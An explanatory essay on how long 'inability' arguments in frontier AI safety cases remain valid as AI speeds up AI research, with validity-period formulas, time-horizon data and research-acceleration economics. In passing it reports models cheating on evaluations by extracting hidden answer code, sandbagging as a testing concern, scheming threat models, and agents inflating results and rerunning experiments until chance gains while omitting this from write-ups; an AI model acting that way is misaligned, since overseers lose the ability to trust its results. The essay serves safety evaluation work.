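# How Long "The Model Cannot Do It" Stays True: Inability Arguments in AI Safety Cases When AI Speeds Up AI Development

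## What an inability argument claims, and what can make it false later

An inability argument is the argument that people can use an AI model without risk of a given catastrophe because the model lacks the capability to cause it. The evidence comes from tests at one point in time, but people then use the model for months while its developer keeps improving it and building the next one. An argument that was sound when the model was tested can therefore go out of date, and this may happen sooner when AI systems help build their successors.

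An inability argument is usually part of a safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues define in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) as an organised, evidence-based argument that people can use a system safely enough in a particular setting. Nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries already use safety cases. The practice grew out of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that fixed design rules did not push companies to examine the safety of whole systems. A safety case has objectives (for instance, that the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, which sets out the conditions under which the case holds, including time limits.

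Inability is one of four categories of argument in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the diamond is safe even unguarded because the robber is an infant who cannot walk. A control argument relies on safeguards, as when the robber could steal the diamond but is in jail. A trustworthiness argument relies on the robber's character, since someone firmly committed to the law will leave the diamond alone. In a deference argument, the owner relies on the word of a security manager, who represents an AI adviser at least as credible as human experts. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these categories in roughly that order as models grow stronger. They rate tests for dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence but weak in scalability, because a model that could automate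 half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities too.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers were still relying mainly on inability arguments in late 2024. An AI system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind has since published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addresses this risk. The company argues that a scheming model would have to be both as stealthy as the best humans and aware of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

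### From a threat to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add an unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The developer breaks this claim into narrower ones until a test can settle each of them. Every step depends on something that was true at the time.

The developer first writes down risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the AI model helps a technical non-expert to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice would. The developer needs to test only the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But the risk models cover only attacks that experts know of at the time. For new types of attack, Goemans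 and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, with one protocol for revising the safety case when the threat changes and another for taking the model offline quickly. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) cannot take it offline, so its argument has to account for threats further in the future.

Next the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits weaknesses in a target system to find a hidden string. Experiments or expert judgement are then used to estimate how well a non-expert with only an internet search would score, and how well an apprentice would. The score at which the model would lift the non-expert to the apprentice's level marks a capability threshold. Once a model reaches that threshold,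 the inability argument no longer holds and other protections become necessary.

Proxy tasks quickly become too easy to support an inability argument. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that all frontier models at the time (the most capable general-purpose ones) had fully solved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s basic cyber tasks since at least February 2026. The developer of such a model can no longer cite failure on easy tasks, so it has to find harder ones and establish again how they relate to human skill.

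The evaluation setting comes third. The model may work alone, work under a human who gives hints, or assist volunteers in an experiment. Its performance depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) that evaluators use to bring out its full ability. The strictest standard in the template is state-of-the-art elicitation, under which evaluators keep refining their methods until the gains diminish and no known technique is likely to bring a large improvement. The known techniques change from month to month, so Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to follow public leaderboards for new ones, though they concede that some people will keep their techniques secret.

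The result is a narrow statement, for example that the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline on one suite of tasks. From it the developer argues step by step to the conclusion that deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Because that conclusion covers future behaviour and the score measures only past performance, Clymer and colleagues add a separate premise that the systems will stay incapable of the proxy tasks "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window". To support this premise, the developer needs a forecast, or monitoring that would catch a change in time. Extending the window requires a reassessment. The argument's validity period is the time for which a developer can rely on it before making it again, and it depends on how far the model is from the threshold and how fast capabilities are growing.

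### How a true claim becomes false

A model can become more capable without any change to its weights, for example through better scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organises its work into steps. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws known as buffer overflows. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show the least a model is able to do but cannot show the most.

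Clymer and colleagues accept the difficulty but think a developer can address it with a large margin between a model's measured capability and the capability threshold. That seems right for a very weak model. It is harder to accept for a model that already does parts of the dangerous task, because a jump like GPT-4 Turbo's could cover the whole margin. A later section discusses how large the margin has to be.

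A second route is to let the model work for longer. The usual measure is the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. That time indicates how hard the task is, though an AI agent often finishes the same task several times faster than a person. METR builds the measure mainly from software tasks and warns that its present tasks give unreliable figures above 16 hours.

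In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, evaluators gave models larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. One recent model's horizon on cyber tasks, at 80% reliability, rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. The smaller test missed an ability the model already had. But as tokens get cheaper, an attack that almost nobody could afford when the model came out may later be affordable for many people. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated company and industrial networks by up to 59% and required no technical sophistication from the operator. On a healthcare benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, and AISI sees the largest gains where an agent can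 check its own work.

Buhl and colleagues plan for some of this growth in their sketch of a safety case. Its scope includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and for additional training that uses over 10% of the original pre-training compute. Once the model passes either limit, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

A claim can also fail because the model's surroundings change. Balesni and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that prepares training data inside an AI company and can call on other language models through an internal connection. If the company replaces those models with stronger ones, the agent can do more without itself changing, and a test run with the old models does not cover this. They add that some abilities may appear only once a system interacts with millions of people and other AI systems. A developer can guard against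 this only if its safety case describes the surroundings, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro case leaves them unclear. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, could not tell whether the "model" in it included scaffolds, long-term memory and tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant one research group or all of Google, roughly 185,000 employees.

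The remaining danger is that a developer applies the claim to a model it has not tested. This may be a successor or a later checkpoint, which is a saved version of the same model after more training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes such a case, in which the institute received a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview after it had already reported on the first. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before. A claim that the model could not complete Cooling Tower would have been true of the first checkpoint, on AISI's evidence, but false of the newer one, even though both had the same product name.

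Developers sometimes carry a claim over to later models as official practice. Barrett and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's model card, or public summary, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level. This is reasonable as long as models improve little between tests. Balesni and colleagues suggest spacing tests by general capability, which can be measured by effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. A method that halves the compute needed for a given ability therefore doubles effective compute, even if the developer buys no new chips.

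Faster development makes all of these failures come sooner, and it matters most for untested successors. The acceleration factor is the current pace of capability progress divided by the pace before AI contributed much to AI research. (It may differ from labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers do their own work with AI help.) If scaffolding improves twice as fast as before, a buffer meant for a year lasts six months. Stronger helper models also arrive more often. But fixed weights still somewhat limit what one model can gain, whereas a successor can benefit from new data, more computation and better algorithms together. If tests are six months apart, a higher acceleration factor means more untested progress between them. Spacing the tests by effective compute avoids this but requires more frequent testing, and a time-horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one to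 two weeks.

Developers may not know at the time that the pace has changed, because estimates of the pace show a change only after it has happened. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of frontier models on cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI did not attribute the change to AI-assisted research, and it left open whether the two models marked a new trend.

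### Doubt near the threshold, and a stated lifetime

An inability argument weakens well before a model crosses the threshold. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a summary of the cyber template, says that confidence in the argument should decrease as test results approach the threshold. Evaluators become less sure that the proxy tasks capture the real danger and that theyеput the threshold in the right place. They also have to take sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test, more seriously. Near the threshold, even a small error of one of these kinds could change the verdict, though none would for a very weak model. The validity period should therefore end some time before the model is forecast to reach the threshold.

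An early example safety case by Balesni and colleagues includes a length of time in its opening claim, that deploying their imaginary agent poses no unacceptable risk "within its 1 year lifetime". The developer in the example tries two inability arguments and both fail, so the case rests on safeguards, with some support from evidence that the agent is not scheming. The developer cannot argue that the agent is unable to scheme, because the underlying model does well on most tests of visible scheming reasoning and the agent's reasoning will not always be monitored in use. Nor can it argue that the agent is unable to do harm, because the agent succeeds about half the time at a simulated data-poisoning attack. The case still depends on a premise about ability, that the agent's capabilities "will not significantly increase during deployment". Balesni and colleagues say that their outline omits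 the evidence for its claims, and it does not derive the year from any rate of progress.

Barrett and colleagues want reviewers to demand that justification. They worry that the developer in the Gemini case is working to build the abilities whose absence its argument depends on, because situational awareness and some of the skills that underlie stealth also make a product more useful. They recommend that the safety case list the observed behaviours that would invalidate it. A developer could turn that list into re-assessment triggers, which are events or measurements that oblige it to redo the assessment before the set date.

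## How to calculate how long the argument lasts

A developer can calculate a validity period from the margin, M, and the baseline pace of progress, r, which is the pace before AI contributed much to AI research. Both must measure progress in the same unit. Doublings of the time horizon are convenient because the horizon has doubled at a roughly constant rate. The formulas below are simplified to show how the validity period depends on these quantities. They apply to a developer's whole line of models, not to one model with fixed weights.

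### Three formulas and one example

If the pace is steady, the validity period T is the margin divided by the pace:

T = M / r

In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, had a 50% time horizon of 162 minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that the inability argument fails at a horizon of 40 hours, about one working week. That is 2,400 minutes, or 14.8 times the estimate, so the margin is about 3.9 doublings. The argument lasts about 27 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 16 months if it doubles every four.

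AI assistance raises the pace. With a constant acceleration factor a, the developer covers a × r doublings per month instead of r, so

T = M / (a r)

If the baseline is one doubling every four months, an acceleration factor of 2 shortens the doubling time to two months, and the 16 months become 8. METR estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic in October 2026, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

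The factor may also keep rising, because better models can speed up work on the models that follow. If acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A simple way to include compounding is to let the pace itself grow exponentially at a rate g, so that after a time t it equals r e^(gt). Adding up the pace over that time gives total progress of (r/g)(e^(gt) − 1). The argument expires when this total equals M, and solving for the time gives

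T = (1/g) ln(1 + gM/r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. When g is close to zero, the result is close to M/r. When g is larger, the argument expires sooner, because the developer covers the last part of the distance fastest.

In the example, suppose that the horizon at first doubles every four months, or three times a year, and that this pace doubles every year. Then g is ln 2, or about 0.69 per year, and gM/r is about 0.9. The natural logarithm of 1.9 is 0.64, and dividing by 0.69 gives 0.92 years, or about 11 months. By then, the horizon doubles about every two months. Doubling the margin would double the validity period at a steady pace, but here the period grows only from 11 months to 18.

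### Choosing the pace and the starting point

The measured pace depends on which years and tasks evaluators include. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In the example, these doubling times give validity periods of about 25, 17 and 11 months. METR changed its tasks for this version, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the two estimates used mostly the same models.

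METR revised its tasks again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The article gives the doubling time in the earlier plot as four months, which is a reasonable figure for a calculation today, though the trend since 2024 is closer to three months.

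A developer also has to take the pace and the acceleration factor from matching periods. A recent doubling time may already include some help from AI, so multiplying that pace by a factor measured against an older pace would count the help twice. The estimate for Anthropic uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, so the 89-day doubling time is the closest match. Twice that pace would mean a doubling about every six weeks, and the argument in the example would last less than six months.

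The starting time horizon is less certain than the doubling rate. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 75 to 350 minutes. At 350 minutes, the model is only 2.8 doublings below the threshold.

| Pace of progress | Validity period from 162 minutes | Validity period from 350 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling every 7 months | 27 months | 19 months |
| One doubling every 4 months | 16 months | 11 months |
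| One doubling every 2 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| One every 4 months at first, with the pace doubling yearly | 11 months | 9 months |

Starting from 350 minutes shortens the validity period by 29% at any steady pace. A developer should use this upper end because an inability argument has to hold even if the model is more capable than the test showed.

The confidence interval leaves out some of the error because METR treats the human times behind its task lengths as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in these times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at one doubling every four months. Some of this error would cancel if the developer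 set the threshold using the same tasks and human times, because it would then shift both the threshold and the measured horizon.

Later measurements suggest that the longer periods in the table were too optimistic. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval included the 40-hour threshold only four months after the test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another company's model. Part of the gap between the two models already existed in late 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. But growth from 320 minutes to 16 hours by March 2026 still implies a doubling every two to three months.

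### How much of the period is usable

A developer cannot use the whole validity period, because it has to test the model, wait for reviewers to check the results, and leave time at the end to put other protections in place. If these steps take a total time L, the usable period is T − L. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks. If review takes another month and putting the other protections in place takes six weeks, L is three months. The usable period in the example is about 24 months at one doubling every seven months, 13 months at one every four, and 5 months at one every two.

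Acceleration shortens the validity period T but not L, the time that testing and review take, unless AI speeds those up too. When the doubling time falls from four months to two, T halves, but the usable period, T − L, shrinks by more than 60%. The usable period reaches zero when the developer's models cross the whole margin within L. If L is three months, this happens when the horizon doubles every 23 days starting from 162 minutes, or every 33 days starting from 350 minutes.

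A stronger model can have no usable period even when progress is much slower. If the horizon doubles every two months, three months of testing, review and response take up 1.5 doublings. A model with a horizon above about 14 hours therefore has no usable period left before the 40-hour threshold. Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, would have had no usable period.

If the pace grows, the developer also has to stop relying on the argument at a shorter horizon. To have three months left before the threshold, it must stop at a horizon of about 24 hours if the doubling time stays at four months, or about 16 hours if the doubling time starts at four months and the pace doubles every year.

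### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that one number can describe a model's capability, but METR (2026) got three very different numbers when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. If the threshold is 40 hours, a horizon of 11.3 hours leaves 1.8 doublings, or about seven months at one doubling every four months. The other two figures are already past the threshold.

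METR considered none of these numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend. This reasoning is a weak basis for a validity period if AI assistance may be changing the trend.

Ability also differs between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, which is most of the margin in the example. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. A period calculated from software tasks may therefore be too short for a danger that depends on judgement, or too long for one in a field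 where models are further ahead.

If a catastrophe requires several abilities, the developer can calculate a period for each and rely on the longest. This fits Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks either stealth or situational awareness, provided that a model needs both to cause severe harm. If any one ability is enough, the argument lasts only as long as the shortest period.

The answer also depends on how the horizon is defined. The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which the model is more reliable than the people METR hired, rather than using a fixed 50% success rate. This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the human-relative horizon was 4.5 hours and the 50% horizon was 2.3 hours. At these rates, reaching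 40 hours from GPT-5's level would take about 6 months on the human-relative measure and about 28 months on METR's.

The two results describe different abilities. On the essay's curve, people succeed at only 22% of 16-hour tasks, so matching them on 40-hour tasks requires much less than 50% success. METR considers its human results weak evidence of what people can do, because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. A developer worried about models replacing human experts may still prefer the human-relative measure. In the essay, growth on that measure looks faster than exponential, though this result is sensitive to the choice of models.

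Progress so far has been fairly smooth, but not entirely. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that much larger training runs had brought no very large jumps, even though the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had sped up. The best fit used separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster. If progress is otherwise steady, a jump of one doubling immediately shortens the validity period by a whole doubling time, and the formulas do not predict such jumps.

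The threshold is also uncertain. If the danger begins at 20 hours instead of 40, the argument lasts 12 months instead of 16, assuming one doubling every four months. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it considered even 20 hours too low to pose the dangers it was studying, which were a more than tenfold speed-up of AI researchers and AI systems that survive and spread independently. But METR had no test to locate the threshold and relied on judgement, based partly on its experience that AI agents do worse in messy practical work than on benchmarks.

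### Gradual progress and sudden danger

A dangerous ability can appear suddenly even when the skill behind it improves smoothly. If an attack has 100 steps and fails when any step fails, a model that completes each step 98% of the time carries out the whole attack 13% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. An attack that needs several different abilities can also become possible suddenly, because the model may already be strong in all but one of them and then gain the last. A developer that watches only for successful attacks may see almost none until shortly before they become common.

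The usual reply is that developers can track the underlying skill, and that success on long tasks rises gradually with it. In the model that METR (2026) fits to its results, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which makes β about 0.8. On this curve the model should already complete about 10% of 40-hour tasks. It would reach 50% after 3.9 more doublings and 90% after roughly another 3.9. At one doubling every four months, the rise from 10% to 90% would take about two and a half years, so evaluators should see occasional successes long before reliable ones. METR also reports that agents have so far tended to "improve somewhat smoothly".

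This reply is good evidence against a jump in average ability, but less reassuring about any particular attack. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Individual tasks can therefore change abruptly from impossible to easy even when the average rises smoothly, and the dangerous task may be one of these. The curve is also uncertain for long tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier checkpoint failed all ten attempts at two tasks that METR expected to take people more than 20 hours, which is consistent with a low success rate but doesn't confirm it.

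Faster progress weakens the reply further, because the warning lasts for a set number of doublings, and each doubling takes less time. At one doubling every two months, success on 40-hour tasks would rise from 10% to 50% in less than eight months.

The formulas still hold if danger can appear suddenly, but that possibility affects where the developer should set the threshold. A 50% success rate is too high a threshold for an attack that people can easily repeat, since ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of at least one success. If the developer in the example set its threshold at 10% success on 40-hour tasks, the fitted curve would put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max almost exactly at that threshold in November 2025, so the validity period would be close to zero at any pace of progress.

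## How AI assistance speeds up the next model

The acceleration factor in the formulas above depends on how much AI models help their developer build better ones. A model speeds up researchers' work, so they can run more and better experiments. The experiments lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute, and training with more effective compute produces a more capable model. The gain shrinks at almost every step, so researchers may work ten times faster while capabilities improve only twice as fast.

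### From faster researchers to a more capable model

The first step is labour uplift. Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. This is worth more than giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people get less than ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person.

Researchers lose some of the time AI saves them because they have to check its work. Suppose an AI agent finishes a ten-hour job in a few minutes, but the researcher needs two hours to check the result. The researcher then gets through such jobs at most five times faster. When the research group Epoch AI gave two models a research project, both inflated their results. Owen and Bye (2026) conclude in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that a human would have to check all of the AI's research carefully.

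Experiments also need computing power, so a researcher who writes code ten times faster cannot run ten times as many experiments on the same chips. Better-chosen experiments and more efficient code ease the shortage, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) still lists experiment compute as a possible bottleneck. It also lists the compute that runs the AI assistants, which may compete with experiments for the same chips.

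Successful experiments make training more efficient. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. But each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI companies have so far made up for this by hiring more researchers and buying more chips.

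Effective compute also depends on training compute, and faster researchers do not give a company more chips. A shortage of good data could keep better algorithms from producing a more capable model, though Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data.

### Cotra's calculation

Cotra starts with the acceleration factor of about 2 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and infers the labour uplift that would explain it.

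If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Let s be the share of growth in effective compute that came from algorithms before the speed-up, measured on a logarithmic scale. To raise overall progress by an acceleration factor a, algorithmic gains must come m times as fast, where

m = 1 + (a − 1)/s

If a is 2 and algorithms supplied half of the growth, m is 3. If they supplied two thirds, m is 2.5. Cotra also gets 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7, which gives an m of 2 to 2.4. But if algorithms supplied only a third of the growth, algorithmic gains would have to come four times as fast, an m of 4, to double overall progress.

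The next step goes from algorithmic gains to labour. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs. If U is the labour uplift, E is the increase in experiment compute beyond its usual growth, and λ is the weight of labour, then

m = U^λ × E^(1−λ)

With no extra experiment compute, E is 1 and the required uplift is U = m^(1/λ). If labour and compute matter equally, λ is one half and the uplift must be the square of m. Values of m from 2 to 3 then give Cotra's range of 4 to 9.

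The answer changes a great deal with the labour share:

| Labour share λ | Uplift needed if m = 2 | Uplift needed if m = 2.5 | Uplift needed if m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

The 0.55 in the table comes from a model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli (2026) also uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Spending figures could narrow the range, because in a Cobb-Douglas model a company that spends its research budget efficiently divides it in proportion to these weights. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending among staff, data and compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides part of this, a snapshot of how the company allocates its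 compute.

Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. A rough calculation supports the size of this adjustment. Suppose that research input (labour and experiment compute combined) normally has to grow by 40% a year to keep algorithmic progress steady. After six months at 2.5 times the usual pace, the company has made 15 months of progress, nine more than usual, so it needs about 29% more research input than it otherwise would. If all of this has to come from labour with a weight of one half, the required uplift rises by a factor of about 1.7, from 6.3 to roughly 10. If research input normally has to double every year, the same calculation gives about 18.

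Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra notes is close to the calculated figure. The agreement is weak support, since other reasonable assumptions would have given 4 or 20. The calculation is more useful for showing how much labour uplift and the acceleration factor can differ. If algorithms supply half of all growth, a tenfold uplift gives an acceleration factor of only 1.5 at a labour share of 0.3, about 2.1 at 0.5, and 3 at 0.7. These figures apply before ideas get harder to find. If a developer used its staff's reported uplift as the acceleration factor in the formula for the validity period, the period would be far too short.

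### Scarce compute

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiment compute. Suppose instead that a 100-day project takes 50 days of researchers' work and 50 days of waiting for experiments, and that neither can substitute for the other. A tenfold uplift shortens the project to 55 days, so algorithmic gains come only about 1.8 times as fast. An unlimited uplift could at most double their pace. If algorithms supply half of all growth, the acceleration factor would never exceed 1.5.

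*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether such limits would stop AI research from accelerating itself. An acceleration factor of 2 is evidence against a limit as strict as the one in the example, unless Anthropic also expanded its experiment compute. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, so outsiders cannot check it.

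Tadepalli thinks Anthropic probably did expand its experiment compute, because each chip becomes more useful when researchers have more ideas to test. In the formula above, if experiment compute grows in step with labour uplift, a 2.5-fold increase in algorithmic gains requires an uplift of only 2.5. Tadepalli calculates that AI would then account for less than half of the acceleration. The validity period of an inability argument made today depends only on the pace of progress, whatever its cause. The cause matters for forecasts, because if extra chips caused much of the speed-up, it may end when the company can no longer add them so quickly.

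### When the loop compounds and when it fades

A more capable model can raise the acceleration factor for the model after it, which makes each validity period shorter than the last. In the example from the previous section, the margin was 3.9 doublings of the time horizon and the baseline pace was one doubling every four months. Suppose the acceleration factor is 2 with the current model and rises by 30% with each new generation. If every new argument started with the same margin, the validity periods would be 7.8, 6.0 and 4.6 months. Subtracting three months for testing, review and response would leave usable periods of 4.8, 3.0 and 1.6 months. In practice the margin also shrinks, because each successor starts closer to the same threshold.

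Whether this continues depends on how strongly better algorithms speed up the search for more of them. Cunningham and colleagues measure such effects as elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. In their basic model of AI-assisted research, the total effect is

total = e₁ + e₂ × e₃

where e₁ is the direct effect of current algorithmic efficiency on the rate at which researchers add to it. It is below 1 when ideas get harder to find. The other two elasticities describe the help from AI: e₃ is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, and e₂ is the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic improvement.

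If the total is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when the company adds no staff or chips. If it is below 1, progress slows unless the company adds more of them. For example, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before if the total is 1.2, and 15% longer if it is 0.8. The elasticities can change, so progress that accelerates at first may slow when compute, data or human judgement runs short.

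AI companies keep adding staff and chips, so a loop with a total below 1 can still bring lasting acceleration. When these inputs grow steadily, the long-run pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to 1/(1 − total). If AI assistance raises the total from 0.5 to 0.75, the pace eventually doubles and then levels off. A loop that fades can therefore still produce an acceleration factor of 2. In that case, validity periods would shorten for a while and then stay about the same length.

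Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress can now accelerate without added inputs. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For progress to accelerate, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, doubling productivity every five points. Based on the speed-up that engineers report, they roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents came into use, which doubles productivity every eight points.

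This is the best available argument that the loop does not yet compound, but it is not strong. The calculation dates from September 2026, before METR published its estimate for Anthropic, and Cunningham and colleagues say that the gain per point has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model. They list several ways an acceleration could fade, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. A developer that plans for a constant acceleration factor is therefore assuming a limit on its growth that nobody has yet measured.

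AI assistance may also improve some abilities faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI training, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. If AI assistance mainly improves the narrow kind, an argument that a model cannot automate AI research would stop holding much sooner than an inability argument about a danger that depends on broad practical skill.

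### Why agents can fail at research and still speed it up

Two tests from 2026 seem hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift. In October, Owen and Bye reported on InnovationEval, in which Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. (GPUs are the chips that run AI experiments.) Each model had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper it had not seen. The paper's technique uses a model's own earlier mistakes to teach it. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the gain from the paper's technique, after Epoch AI adjusted for the slower training it caused and excluded improvements from outside the permitted scope. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

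Both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. This appeared only in passing in Fable 5's write-up and was missing from Sol's. The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still did not match it. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote those papers review the results. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus GPU time. They completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own,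 but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after weak tests. They never fundamentally changed their approach again, although their own AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

The sample is small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near. But the papers were poor enough that these biases probably did not change the result. The study's findings and Epoch AI's results together are good evidence that the tested models could not replace a research team.

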